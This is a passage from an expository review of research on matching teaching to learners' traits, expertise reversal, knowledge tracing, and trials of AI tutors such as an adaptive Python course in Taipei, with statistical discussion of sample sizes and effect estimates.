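Others blame the studies. Whitener reports that Cronbach and Snow themselves complained of small samples, selective reporting, and researchers who tested many hypotheses at once. Shute and Towle add that classroom experiments were noisy because teachers, materials and classrooms all differed. They expected experiments with computer tutors to be less noisy, since a program can give thousands of students the same lesson except for the feature under study.

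A simpler possibility is that most interactions are real but tiny. Von Hippel and Schuetze report that the median interaction in psychology is only 0.05 SD, so in half of cases the characteristic studied changes a treatment's effect by that much or less. In four large projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and social science, about half of the average effects replicated, compared with one in five interactions. Most of these experiments were not about teaching, but the pattern matches what Cronbach and Snow found.

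### Less able learners and structured teaching

The best-supported interactions in the handbook involved general ability. In Shavelson's summary, students of above-average ability gained from having to organize and interpret material themselves, while students of below-average ability gained from highly structured teaching. In a structured lesson, the teacher or program sets the order, explains each step and tells students what to do next.

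A plausible reason is that able students can organize a topic on their own, so a lesson that does it for them may get in their way, while weaker students need the help. Whitener calls this the compensatory approach, because the teaching makes up for something the learner lacks. But she also describes a preferential approach, in which teaching works best when it draws on what the learner already does well. Together, the two theories can explain almost any result. Diagrams could help students with poor spatial ability by compensating for a weakness, or students with good spatial ability by building on a strength, so a developer can't tell from the theories alone which students should get them.

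Pashler and colleagues reviewed several experiments on ability and structure. The table gives six of them, along with an experiment of Whitener's own.

| Study | Teaching compared | Result | Crossover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freebody and Tirre, 180 sixth graders | Fixed sequence of reading skills, or discussion of texts | Lower ability predicted to do better with the sequence, higher ability with discussion | Possibly, but neither difference was clearly real |
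| Cramer and colleagues, fourth graders | Teacher-led or self-paced lessons on fractions | Lower ability better with the teacher, higher ability better at their own pace | Yes, on the harder problems |
| Janicki and Peterson, 117 pupils | Individual work on set exercises, or small groups with some choice | No interaction with ability | No |
| Greene, fifth and sixth graders | Set exercises or self-chosen ones | No interaction with ability | No |
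| Peterson and colleagues, 146 ninth graders | Lectures, or inquiry and discussion | Higher ability better with lectures, lower ability better with inquiry or discussion | Yes, on multiple-choice questions |
| Callender and McDaniel, college-age readers | Textbook chapter with or without questions in it | Questions helped weak comprehenders and slightly hindered strong ones | Only across two kinds of test question |
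| Whitener, 118 university students | More or less support in a course on preparing tax returns | Everyone did better with more support, and abler students gained most | No |

The experiment on fractions shows the clearest crossover in the expected direction. Among pupils who had the teacher-led lessons, those with lower ability even scored slightly higher on the harder problems than those with higher ability. But the ability test measured how well children could find a simple shape hidden in a complicated one, and the harder problems required them to divide diagrams in new ways. The result may therefore apply to a narrow skill closely related to the task, rather than to general ability.

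Peterson's experiment found a crossover in the opposite direction from the one the theory predicts. Lectures leave students less freedom than inquiry does, yet the less able students did worse with lectures. The researchers suggested afterward that lectures are demanding in another way, because students have to pay attention, take notes and memorize. Pashler and colleagues point out that this doesn't explain why the able students did worse with the other methods. But the suggestion does show that "structure" can mean several things. A chatbot's long, well-organized explanation is structured in one sense, but it leaves a struggling student with a lot to hold in mind.

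The effect of ability in Whitener's experiment also went against the theory, since abler students gained more from extra support. The support helped everyone, so ability would matter in deciding who should get it only if supporting every student was too expensive. In that case, it should go to the abler students first.

Whitener also did a meta-analysis of education studies. She compared how steeply results rose with ability under more and less supportive teaching, and concluded that ability and support interact. This is better evidence than any single small study. However, the slopes could differ even if every student learned more with more support, so her finding doesn't establish that anyone would learn more with less.

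Callender and McDaniel measured a specific ability, how well readers build a coherent picture of what they read. Questions placed in a textbook chapter helped weak comprehenders remember the points the questions covered but did not affect their memory of the rest of the chapter. Strong comprehenders gained nothing on those points and remembered the rest slightly better without questions. Pashler and colleagues consider such specific abilities more promising than general ones, though they note that this experiment was done in a laboratory with a single chapter.

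These experiments support a weaker claim than the one in Shavelson's summary. Less able learners often need more structure than able learners do, but there is little evidence that able learners usually do better with less structure.

### Locus of control, anxiety and the Big Five

The personality studies that Pashler and colleagues reviewed concern locus of control. People with an internal locus of control think their successes and failures depend on their own actions, while people with an external one attribute them to forces outside their control. Researchers expected the first group to do better when left to work things out and the second to do better with guidance.

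Horak and Horak tested this with 102 trainee elementary school teachers who studied geometry for two weeks. Some classes learned rules and applied them to examples, while others saw only the examples. On basic questions, each method worked better for the trainees predicted to benefit from it, but this interaction was only marginally significant. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between the classes or their instructors could have affected the result.

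McLeod and Adams ran three similar experiments and found a significant interaction in only one, which compared students working individually with an instructor's help to students working in groups of four. The interaction had disappeared by a second test several weeks later, the most important test for lasting learning.

Janicki and Peterson's experiment with fractions found no interaction with ability, but it found one with a combined measure of locus of control and attitudes to mathematics. The 36% of pupils who took most responsibility for their own learning did better in small groups, including on a delayed test. The other 64% did equally well either way. So a school could get the same results by putting everyone in small groups as by testing pupils' personalities and matching the teaching to them.

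Researchers looked for similar interactions with anxiety. *Más allá de las dos disciplinas de la Psicología científica*, the Spanish edition of Cronbach's 1975 address, cites a study by Dowaliby and Schumer on anxiety and teacher-centered or student-centered college classes. Anxiety is harder for a tutor to adapt to because it also changes with circumstances. A student who is tense at the start of a course may relax after a few correct answers, but a tutor that relied on her first questionnaire would still treat her as anxious.

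These findings concern locus of control, which is not one of the Big Five traits, so they don't show how a developer should use a Big Five score. The personality-aware tutor PATS uses Big Five scores, but its evaluation relied on simulated conversations, which can't show whether real students learn more.

### Why small studies miss interactions and invent them

A study of a teaching method's average effect compares two large groups. To find an interaction, researchers divide the learners in half by ability or personality, measure the method's advantage in each half, and compare the two. Each advantage is estimated from only half the learners, and the comparison combines the errors in both, so the margin of error on an interaction is twice as large as on the average effect. Because margins of error shrink with the square root of the sample size, detecting an interaction takes four times as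 many learners as detecting an average effect of the same size.

To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% threshold, researchers need about 4 × 7.85 / d² learners in total, where d is the average effect in standard deviations. For an interaction, they need about 16 × 7.85 / d², where d is now the difference between the method's advantages in two equally sized groups.

| What the researchers want to detect | Learners needed |
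|---|---|
| A method that is 0.3 SD better on average | 350 |
| An advantage that differs by 0.3 SD between two groups | 1,400 |
| An advantage that differs by 0.15 SD between two groups | 5,600 |
| A 0.3 SD interaction that occurs in only one of two subjects | 5,600 |

The last row shows why Cronbach's "hall of mirrors" of interactions was so hard to study. Each further condition doubles the margin of error again, so a study needs a sample four times as large to keep the same precision.

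Showing a true crossover can take more learners than showing an interaction. If one group does 0.15 SD better with the first method and the other does 0.15 SD better with the second, the interaction is 0.3 SD. But to have an 80% chance in each group of showing that it does better with its own method, researchers need about 1,400 learners per group, or 2,800 in total.

Whitener reports that Cronbach and Snow recommended at least 100 learners for each method. With 200 learners in two equal ability groups, a study can reliably detect an interaction only if one method's advantage over the other differs by about 0.8 SD between the groups. Most of the studies in the earlier table were even smaller, so they could have missed real interactions. The interactions they did find are probably exaggerated, because only a large estimate can reach significance in a small study.

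Many researchers divided learners at the median into "high" and "low" ability groups, which treats a student just above the middle like the best in the class. Using the full range of scores, as Cronbach and Snow advised, gives about as much information from 640 learners as a median split gives from 1,000.

Unreliable tests make the problem worse. If a personality questionnaire has a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people, some learners are put in the wrong group. An interaction of 0.3 SD then shrinks to about 0.25 SD, and the sample needed to detect it rises from 1,400 to 2,000. A larger sample can help researchers detect the smaller effect, but the tutor still has to act on the same inaccurate scores, so part of the benefit of matching is lost.

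Other problems can make an interaction appear where none exists. Suppose a new method would add 15 points to everyone's score on a test with a maximum of 100. Weaker students rise from 55 to 70, but stronger students, who would have scored 92 anyway, can gain only 8. The new method appears to help weaker students more because the test was too easy to measure everything the stronger ones had learned. A test that is too hard can similarly hide gains among weaker students. Neither problem can make the better method look worse, so a crossover is stronger evidence of a real interaction than a difference in the size of a benefit.

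Testing many traits at once also produces false positives. Von Hippel and Schuetze illustrate the problem using 92 teacher-training programs in Texas. Seven differed significantly from the average in their effect on pupils' reading scores, but chance alone would have produced four or five. After a correction for the number of comparisons, none was clearly different.

### What better statistical methods find

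*Beyond linear regression* (Edelsbrunner, Tetzlaff and colleagues, 2025) argues that if past studies were too weak to find real interactions, better statistical methods should find some. Most researchers in this field use linear regression, which assumes that each extra point of ability changes a teaching method's advantage by the same amount. It would miss a teaching method that helps only students in the middle. They also usually analyze one trait at a time, although the effect of a student's reasoning ability may depend on how well she reads.

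They demonstrated the alternatives by reanalyzing an experiment with 593 fifth and sixth graders in 38 classes. The children were learning to design a fair scientific test by changing only one thing at a time. Half of each class, chosen at random, watched demonstrations with explicit explanations and then practiced, first with guidance and later on their own. The other half investigated for themselves.

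In the ordinary linear analysis, explicit teaching raised scores by 0.41 SD on average. This advantage grew by 0.11 SD for each additional SD of reasoning ability (95% range 0.00 to 0.21). As in Whitener's experiment, more able learners gained more from the more structured teaching. If the estimate is right, explicit teaching would be the better method for all children except those more than 3.7 SD below average in reasoning, or about one child in 10,000.

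The second analysis used additive regression, which can fit curves as well as straight lines. It favored interactions between teaching method and all three measured traits (reasoning, reading and prior knowledge of the strategy). With explicit teaching, for example, reading ability mattered mainly among the weaker readers. Perhaps children need to read well enough to follow the explanations, and reading better than that doesn't help.

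The third was Bayesian, meaning it combined the data with the researchers' prior expectations. This can improve estimates from a limited sample if the expectations are sound, but can mislead if they aren't. The researchers expected guidance to make reasoning ability matter less, and the estimated interaction with reasoning fell from 0.11 to 0.08. They describe the interactions with reading and prior knowledge as clearly different from zero, but the ranges for all three interactions in their results table include zero.

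Finally, they sorted the children into five profiles by their combination of scores. Explicit teaching had no visible effect on children who scored low on everything or high on everything. It clearly helped those in between, as well as a group who reasoned poorly but read well and already knew something about the strategy. The linear analysis had missed the benefit to this last group because it treated weak reasoning as a disadvantage regardless of a child's other skills.

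Edelsbrunner and colleagues make a good case that linear regression can hide differences between learners. But they don't report a group in any of the four analyses that learned more by investigating alone, so a school would still give every child the explicit lesson. The profiles are useful because they suggest that the lowest-scoring children need something neither lesson provided, which is a reason to design a third method, as Cronbach had urged.

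The four analyses also differ on which traits matter and where. Flexible methods can fit chance patterns as well as real ones, so von Hippel and Schuetze advise researchers to check whether an interaction still appears under a different statistical model. Here the interaction with reasoning was only just significant in one analysis and not clearly different from zero in another.

Small samples are one of the main reasons given for not finding interactions, but companies that run AI tutors can recruit far more learners than Cronbach and Snow could. The trial of study exercises in online courses was large enough and found no clear gain from personalizing, but it didn't use measures of ability or personality. A trial of similar size with good tests of both would be worth running.

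### The case for teaching everyone the same way

Pashler and colleagues advise looking first for methods that help everyone. The improvements to lesson design described earlier support this advice, because they have effects of about 0.3 to 0.7 SD and a developer can make them without knowing anything about the learner.

Matching would need very strong interactions to compete. Suppose two methods are equally good on average, which is the most favorable case for matching, and one method's advantage changes by a fixed amount for each standard deviation of a trait. Giving every learner the better method then raises the average by 0.4 times that amount. The gain would be 0.04 SD with the 0.11 SD from the experiment on scientific reasoning, and 0.02 SD with von Hippel and Schuetze's median of 0.05 SD. Even the 0.47 SD from Böhm's comparison of film and text would give only 0.19 SD. A gain of 0.3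 SD would require the advantage to change by 0.75 SD for each standard deviation of the trait.

A tutor that tracked many traits could do better. Ten unrelated traits that each changed the advantage by 0.11 SD would together allow a gain of about 0.14 SD. This is the best argument for using software, since no teacher could weigh ten scores for every pupil. But the gain would require accurate estimates of all ten interactions, and researchers have had trouble establishing even one.

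Psychology research also gives a reason to expect useful interactions to be rare. Von Hippel and Schuetze cite reviews of repeated psychology experiments in which effects varied most where the average effect was large. If the same is true of teaching, a method's advantage will vary most when the method is much better on average, and such a method will usually be the best choice for nearly everyone.

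The evidence for good uniform teaching also has weaknesses. About half of average effects failed to reappear in the four replication projects, so some of the gains from better lesson design may be smaller than they look. Cronbach doubted that experiments could identify a lasting best course. In a 1963 paper that Shavelson quotes, he argued that average differences between courses are usually small compared with differences among the students taking them, and that more work on the course that did worse could easily reverse the result.

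The comparison also slightly understates the case for matching, because developers can do both. The gains from lesson design come from improving badly designed lessons, so a developer can get them only once. After that, a further 0.04 SD from matching might still be worth having if it cost almost nothing.

It could have other drawbacks, however. Whitener describes an objection by Merrill, who thought that students should learn to adapt to their lessons because most situations outside school won't adapt to them. This objection applies especially to structured teaching. If a tutor decides from an ability test that a student needs every step laid out, and never revises that decision, the student gets no practice at organizing a topic herself. She may have needed the steps only because the topic was new to her. Edelsbrunner and colleagues consider the interaction between teaching method and prior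 knowledge of a subject to be perhaps the only one that tends to hold across subjects, ages and types of test.

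## Adapting to what the learner currently knows

Tetzlaff and colleagues think that Cronbach and his successors found so few dependable interactions partly because they measured each learner once and treated the score as fixed. A pupil who has never studied fractions can get the same low test score as one who forgot them over the summer. The second pupil may need only a short reminder, and after that her old score is a poor guide to what she should do next.

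Tetzlaff and colleagues support this view by comparing two kinds of software. Many e-learning programs test learners only at the start and assign them to one of a few groups for the whole course. They cite a meta-analysis by Lahti and colleagues in which nurses learned no more from e-learning than from ordinary instruction. Intelligent tutoring systems, an older kind of tutoring software, update their estimate of the learner throughout the course, and several meta-analyses have found that students learn more from them than from ordinary teaching.

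This comparison is suggestive at best, because intelligent tutoring systems also tend to give immediate feedback and hints. Tetzlaff and colleagues acknowledge that this research can't isolate how a particular adaptation works for a particular kind of learner. Experiments that vary how much help learners get provide better evidence.

### When help stops helping

Suppose Ines has just started studying circuits, and her tutor shows her how to find the current from a 6-volt battery through 10-ohm and 20-ohm resistors in series. The tutor adds the resistances to get 30 ohms, divides 6 by 30 to get 0.2 amps, and explains each step. Without this worked example, she might try formulas at random. A month later, she can solve such problems in her head, and the same explanation hinders her.

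Guidance that helps beginners does not help people who already know the subject, and can even hinder them. Educational psychologists call this pattern expertise reversal. Tetzlaff and colleagues, who take the term from the psychologist Slava Kalyuga, treat it as a special kind of aptitude-treatment interaction, in which the aptitude is knowledge that the lesson itself can change. They cite an experiment by Rey and Fischer in which reading a short text was enough to change how well the next lesson worked.

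"Expertise" here means knowledge of the task at hand. Ines can be advanced at series circuits and a beginner at parallel ones, so a tutor that labelled her "advanced" overall would give her too little help with parallel circuits.

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory. People can hold only a few new pieces of information in mind at once. A beginner has to keep track of the voltage, both resistances and the rule for combining them, and a worked example spares her from also searching for a method. An experienced student recognizes the whole arrangement as a series circuit and already has a method. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* explains that she may have to check the explanation in a worked example against what she already knows, which interrupts her thinking and uses up attention. *Rethinking pre-training*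 similarly describes detailed instruction as redundant for such learners and often a cause of overload.

Another explanation, besides overload, is motivation. According to *One Size Doesn't Fit All*, a Learning and the Brain article for teachers, support helps beginners feel competent but makes more knowledgeable students feel less free. If overload is the main cause, an advanced student should learn less even from explanations she is happy to read, whereas if loss of freedom is the main cause, explanations should do little harm as long as she can choose whether to open them.

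The main evidence for the size of the effect is a 2025 meta-analysis, *A cornerstone of adaptivity*, by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod. As Learning and the Brain reports, they pooled 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. With more support rather than less, learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 SD better, while those with a lot of prior knowledge did 0.428 SD worse.

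This is a true crossover. The advantage of extra support differs by 0.93 SD between the two groups, far more than von Hippel and Schuetze's median of 0.05 SD.

The value of adapting is smaller, because a sensible school would already be using the best uniform method. If half the learners are beginners and half are advanced, giving everyone more support is slightly better than giving everyone less. Reducing support for only the advanced half would then raise their scores by 0.43 SD and the overall average by 0.21 SD. If only a fifth of the learners were advanced, the average would rise by 0.09 SD. With an even split, if the tutor put a quarter of each half in the wrong group, the gain would fall from 0.21 to 0.10 SD, because some beginners would lose support they needed.

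Even 0.10 SD is more than the 0.04 SD that seemed possible from adapting to reasoning ability. But these figures probably overstate what an ordinary class would gain. The studies averaged about 100 participants each, and small studies that find a crossover are easier to publish than small studies that don't. Researchers looking for the effect also have good reason to compare clear beginners with very knowledgeable learners, and a lot of help with very little, while most students in a class are somewhere in between. Learning and the Brain points out that no exact line separates low from high prior knowledge, or a little support from a lot.

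The effect also varied between studies. It was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies had examined it in primary schools. A developer making a reading tutor for seven-year-olds therefore has much less evidence to draw on than one making a physics tutor for undergraduates.

Some kinds of help have the opposite pattern. In *Training for Coherence Formation When Learning From Text and Picture*, learners were trained to combine a text with its accompanying picture. On average, the training did not improve recall or comprehension. It improved recall only for learners who already knew enough about the subject, and may have hindered the others. One plausible reason is that learners had to learn the technique as well as the material. Ines's tutor could likewise hinder her by teaching a general technique for reading diagrams while she is still unsure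 what a resistor does.

Expertise reversal also doesn't prove that a tutor has to track each learner. Every student in a circuits course starts as a beginner and should know a good deal by the end. A teacher could give the whole class full worked examples in the first week, partly completed ones in the second, and problems to solve unaided in the third. This uniform schedule follows the progress of a typical student. Tracking individuals improves on it only if students reach each stage at different times.

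### Where learners start and how fast they improve

Students could reach a stage at different times because they start with different knowledge or learn at different speeds. Starting knowledge is easier to adapt to, since a short test can measure it. Learning speed would be more like a trait, and a tutor would have to watch each student for a while to estimate it.

Kenneth Koedinger and colleagues tried to separate students' initial knowledge from their learning rate in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate* (2023). They analyzed 1.3 million observations in 27 datasets from online practice systems, in courses from elementary school to college. For each student, they estimated accuracy at the start of practice and improvement with each further chance to practice a skill. Initial accuracy was about 55% in the weaker half of students and 75% in the stronger half, but students improved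 at very similar rates, typically by about 2.5 percentage points (0.1 in log odds) with each chance to practice.

At that rate, a student who starts at 55% needs about 12 practice opportunities to reach 80% accuracy, while one who starts at 75% needs about three. If a tutor gave both seven, the weaker student would stop too soon and the stronger one would waste time. The same kind of practice suits both students, but in different amounts. Adapting the amount can therefore be worthwhile even where researchers find no crossover between teaching methods.

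Researchers found much the same in chemistry. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* analyzes more than 612,000 student interactions with an online general chemistry course at two-year colleges. Students with weaker math preparation started out knowing less about the mathematical topics but improved at almost the same rate as everyone else.

A much broader meta-analysis, *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning* (Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues, 2021), reached a similar conclusion. Knowledge before a lesson had a correlation of 0.53 with knowledge afterward, but only −0.06 with the amount gained. Students who started ahead tended to finish ahead, but they didn't gain noticeably more.

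These results don't show that everyone learns equally fast. Students in Koedinger's datasets had usually attended a lecture or done some reading before they practiced, so anyone who learned more from that instruction counted as starting with more knowledge. The researchers also measured improvement per practice opportunity rather than per hour, and some students take much longer on each problem. Their statistical model pulls uncertain estimates toward the average, which can make students look more alike than they are. Still, the results support measuring what students know over labelling them fast or slow learners.

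### Bayesian knowledge tracing

The classic way for software to follow a student's knowledge is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson published in 1994. It treats each skill as either learned or not learned, and keeps a running probability, p, that the student has learned it. It also uses three other probabilities:

- s, the chance of a slip, where a student who has the skill gives a wrong answer
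- g, the chance of a lucky guess, where a student who lacks the skill gives a right answer
- t, the chance that a student who lacks the skill learns it from one problem

After each answer, the software updates p using Bayes' rule:

**After a right answer: p₁ = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]**

**After a wrong answer: p₁ = ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]**

It then allows for what the student may have learned from the problem:

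**p₂ = p₁ + (1 − p₁)t**

Suppose the tutor estimates a 40% chance that Ines can calculate the current in a series circuit, and that s is 0.1, g is 0.2 and t is 0.15. If she answers correctly, p₁ is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75%. Allowing for learning raises this to 79%. If she answers incorrectly, the estimate drops to 8%, then rises to 22% because she may have learned from her mistake.

A second right answer would raise the estimate from 79% to just over 95%, a common threshold for moving on to harder material. So two right answers are enough to change what the tutor does, and a few errors would change it back. A learning-style label from a questionnaire isn't automatically corrected as the learner works.

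The standard method uses the same t for every student practicing a given skill. Koedinger's results suggest this simplification may be fairly close to the truth.

Help from a chatbot causes a more serious problem, because it makes a right answer weaker evidence of skill. Suppose Ines asks for hints until the answer is nearly obvious, so that a student without the skill would get it right 60% of the time. A right answer then raises the estimate from 40% to only 58%, rather than 79%. If the software ignores the hints, it will soon count her as having mastered series circuits, though a test without the tutor may show that she hasn't.

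### Why trials of whole tutors don't test adaptation

The best-known trials of AI tutors can't show whether tracking a student's knowledge helps, because they compare one complete way of teaching with another. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin and colleagues reported one of these trials in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). According to *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, the researchers divided 194 students in a large physics course into two groups and compared lessons from an AI tutor with in-class lessons on the same material. The classes were a demanding comparison, because students worked on problems together and got feedback instead of listening to a lecture. Students learned significantly more in less time with the AI tutor.

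The AI tutor gave each student private attention and let her work at her own speed. Either could have produced the gain without the tutor estimating what she knew. Much of the teaching was the same for every student. KQED reports that students did the same activities with the tutor as in class, and that Kestin gave the tutor the feedback notes he had planned to use in class. The trial supports giving everyone a well-designed lesson at least as much as it supports adapting lessons to each student.

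The trial by the LearnLM Team and Eedi has a similar limitation because the human tutors could also adapt. To measure the effect of adaptation, the researchers would have needed a third group whose AI tutor was just as clear and patient but followed a fixed plan.

Pooling many such trials doesn't solve the problem. Meta-analyses of "adaptive learning systems" have reported average effects of 0.70 and 1.48 SD. The larger effect would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 93rd, and is about four times the average effect of human tutoring. If the comparison group had ordinary lessons, the 1.48 figure includes the effect of everything else the software did, such as instant feedback and extra practice.

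The word "adaptive" also covers very different things. *Personalization through adaptivity or adaptability*, by Chernikova, Sommerhoff and colleagues, draws on 217 studies of simulations in higher education. As its title indicates, it distinguishes adaptivity, where the system makes the adjustments, from adaptability, where learners make them. An average over both can't show whether the software's estimate of the learner was useful.

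Small studies are another reason for caution. Chung and colleagues examined the studies in a meta-analysis of teaching with ChatGPT and found that the typical group had about 36 students and about 70% of the studies of learning performance lasted eight weeks or less. A trial with two groups of 36 can reliably detect only effects of about 0.66 SD or more, so its statistically significant results are probably exaggerated.

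Chung and colleagues also listed 31 earlier comparisons from trials of adaptive learning software in mathematics, science and computing. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers compared the software with:

| Comparison group | Comparisons | Significant gain | Mixed or partial gain | No significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of material | 10 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Existing curriculum or usual practice | 9 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
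| Human expert's choice (in two cases, random choice too) | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Problems of rising difficulty (in one case, knowledge tracing too) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Another fixed rule | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Learner's own choice | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Beating a random order means little, since no competent teacher would use one. The comparisons with human experts are more encouraging, though one measured the time students took and another counted concepts rather than using a test score. None of the three comparisons with problems of rising difficulty found a significant gain, but with only 73, 92 and 212 learners, they would probably have missed any effect smaller than about 0.4 SD. The list may be incomplete, because Chung and colleagues found many of the studies by asking AI models to search for them.

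Good evidence is scarce in research on AI and learning generally. Education Week reported in November 2026 that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers had found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students in these studies generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

### How the Taipei tutor chose problems

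The Python course in Taipei is the best test so far, because only the order of the practice problems differed between its two groups. It had ten modules, each with a bank of 40 problems at four levels of difficulty. Students usually had to solve 15 problems per module, and had to get each one right before moving on.

This last rule made ordinary knowledge tracing useless, because students could resubmit a program until it worked. Everyone who moved on had eventually succeeded, while typing errors meant that few succeeded on the first try. Chung and colleagues therefore counted attempts, using a language model to identify the resubmissions that changed the code's logic and ignore those that only fixed typos or spacing. This count explained 14% of the variation in students' learning outcomes, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions.

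The tutor assumed that students need fewer attempts as they learn, until they reach a personal minimum. It described each student by the number of attempts she needed at first, the minimum she would eventually reach, and her learning speed. After each problem, the gap between her current number of attempts and her minimum shrinks:

**New gap = old gap × e^(−speed × (1.2 + difficulty))**

Difficulty runs from 0 for easy problems to 3 for very hard ones, so under the model, students learn more from harder problems. The designers nevertheless told the tutor to match difficulty to skill rather than always choose the hardest problems. It aimed for easy problems while more than 60% of the original gap remained, medium ones down to 40%, hard ones down to 20%, and very hard ones after that.

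Learning speed, which ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 in the model, makes a big difference under these rules. If the tutor always gave problems at the target difficulty, a student with a speed of 0.5 would be ready for very hard problems after solving two easier ones, while a student with a speed of 0.1 would need to solve nine.

The tutor couldn't measure any of these numbers directly. It kept a set of possible descriptions of the student and gave more weight to those that fitted her latest number of attempts. Before choosing each problem, it simulated the next ten. The designers had set the difficulty targets by hand after a pilot study, so the tutor chose problems to match their idea of a suitable challenge. Only the exam could show whether that idea helped students learn.

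### Who gained from the adaptive order

Students with the fixed order averaged about 32 out of 100 on the exam. The adaptive order added about 3.5 points, which is the 0.15 SD gain reported earlier for the 770 students in the main analysis.

The size of the gain depends partly on which students are counted. Of the 1,047 who enrolled, Chung and colleagues excluded 94 who had no exam result and 29 flagged for cheating, as they had planned before the trial. They also excluded 154 final-year students on a faster schedule, because technical delays had left them without the adaptive algorithm for about half of their course. This exclusion was reasonable, but it was not planned. With these 154 students included, the estimated effect is about 0.115 SD and no longer significant at the 5% level.

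Beginners, who made up 53% of the sample, appeared to get nearly all the benefit. They gained 0.215 SD, while students who already had some Python skill gained 0.008 SD. The evidence that adaptive ordering helps beginners more is weaker than these two figures make it look, because a direct test of the difference between the groups gave a p-value of 0.066. The result for experienced students is also too imprecise to rule out an effect, since it is compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.2 SD to a gain of the same size.

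Students at less selective schools gained 0.173 SD, compared with 0.039 SD at more selective ones. That difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.328).

Even if the difference between beginners and experienced students is real, it isn't expertise reversal, because neither group clearly did worse with the adaptive order. A school could therefore give that order to everyone. In this experiment, prior knowledge matters because the algorithm uses it to choose the next problem, not because it helps decide who should have an adaptive tutor.

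The researchers also randomly assigned students to chatbots with different teaching styles. One encouraged students to discover ideas for themselves, another gave structured practice with immediate feedback, and a third acted as a "learning buddy". The styles made no significant difference to exam scores. The choice of problem apparently mattered more than the chatbot's teaching style, though a style effect of 0.1 SD would have been hard to detect.

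### Engagement or harder problems

Both groups completed almost the same number of problems, so the adaptive group didn't do better simply by solving more of them. But its members spent more time on the platform and made about 77 more attempts over the course. A language model also scored their conversations with the chatbot as more productive. They asked the chatbot for more explanations and fewer answers.

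Chung and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the exam gain came from this extra effort. This method splits a treatment's effect into a part that passes through another variable and a part that doesn't. In separate analyses, time on the platform accounted for about 0.19 SD of the gain and the number of attempts for about 0.15 SD. The remainder was close to zero in both, so engagement appeared to explain the whole gain.

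The researchers acknowledge that this analysis can't establish cause, because they randomized the order of problems but not the amount of effort. Conscientious students may both practice longer and do better in exams for other reasons. The researchers calculate that a correlation of about 0.3 between unmeasured influences on effort and on exam scores would reduce the estimated engagement effect to zero.

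"Engagement" may also be the wrong name for what the study measured. The adaptive group got harder problems on average, and harder problems take more time and more attempts even for a student who is no more motivated than before. The tutor's own model assumes that a student will need four times as many attempts on a very hard problem as on an easy one. The extra effort could therefore be due to the harder problems. A tutor that gave everyone harder problems might have produced the same gain without estimating anything about the students.

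The researchers tried to rule this out using the pilot study, which assigned difficulty at random. Average difficulty had no significant effect on exam scores, but the analysis included only 28 students, so the result is compatible with either no benefit or a large one. More usefully, harder problems seemed to help pilot students with prior Python skill more than beginners. If difficulty alone had produced the gain in the main trial, experienced students should have gained the most, but they showed no measurable gain. This counts against difficulty as the sole explanation, though 28 students are too few to rule it out.

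The choice of fixed order matters for the same reason. Chung and colleagues simulate it as nine easy problems followed by two medium, two hard and two very hard ones. If students in the trial had a similar sequence, they spent more than half of each module on easy problems. A fixed order that moved on after four or five might have worked better. A follow-up trial could test several fixed orders first and compare the tutor with the best of them.

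### Tracking knowledge or predicting speed

The Taipei tutor relied on more than the student's current knowledge. Before each module, it also predicted whether she would be a fast or slow learner, based partly on how she had worked in earlier modules. The prediction could change from one module to the next, but it carried information about her from one topic to another, much as a trait does.

These predictions were only moderately accurate. In a test on pilot data, the model correctly classified 73 of 102 cases, while always guessing the more common category would have been right in 56. The model got 71 right without the information that language models had extracted from students' code and conversations. Koedinger's results give another reason to doubt the predictions, because a student who seems to learn loops quickly may have met them before.

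The trial can't show how much of the exam gain came from predicting speed and how much from following students' progress, because every student in the adaptive group got both. Some indication comes from simulations in which Chung and colleagues scored each method by how closely it matched difficulty to skill, with 1 as a perfect score. The fixed order scored 0.58. A version of the tutor that started with the same estimates for every student and updated them as each one worked scored 0.93. Adding the personal predictions raised this only to 0.94. Nearly all the benefit in the simulations came from adjusting to students' work on the current topic, though the simulated students followed the tutor's model exactly, which real students don't.

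## Can an AI tutor infer traits well enough to act on them?

Older tutoring software had little information about students beyond their right and wrong answers. A language model can also use what a student writes, which reflects personality to some extent. If a student apologizes for every mistake, an AI tutor might infer that she is anxious and reassure her more, without giving her a questionnaire. The tutor can change its manner very easily, because the same model can be brisk with one student and gentle with the next.

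*Integrating Generative Artificial Intelligence with Learning Style Models* (Nawarathne, Haddela and Kodagoda, 2026) reviews 41 studies and makes a hopeful case for learning styles. It argues that earlier software could only assign learners to ready-made material, while a language model can adapt in real time and produce several kinds of content. The paper acknowledges the criticism of learning styles and proposes that the AI offer the same content in several formats and let students choose, rather than match each student to a fixed style. The tutor therefore wouldn't need to infer a style.

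The evidence is more encouraging for personality. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial language models rate people's Big Five traits from recorded streams of thought and daily video diaries. The ratings matched people's own questionnaire answers at least about as well as other people's ratings usually do, and they also predicted daily behavior and mental health. But a video diary contains much more personal material than a tutoring conversation about resistors.

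### How accurate the tutor has to be

In the earlier worked example, group A averages 70 points with method 1 and 60 with method 2, while group B averages 62 and 66. Perfect matching gives an average of 68, and giving everyone method 1 gives 66. If the tutor correctly places a share q of each group and misplaces the rest, the result is:

**Average = 68q + 61(1 − q) = 61 + 7q**

This is better than method 1 for everyone only if q is above 5/7, or about 71%.

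| Learners placed correctly | Average score | Compared with method 1 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 64.5 | −1.5 |
| 60% | 65.2 | −0.8 |
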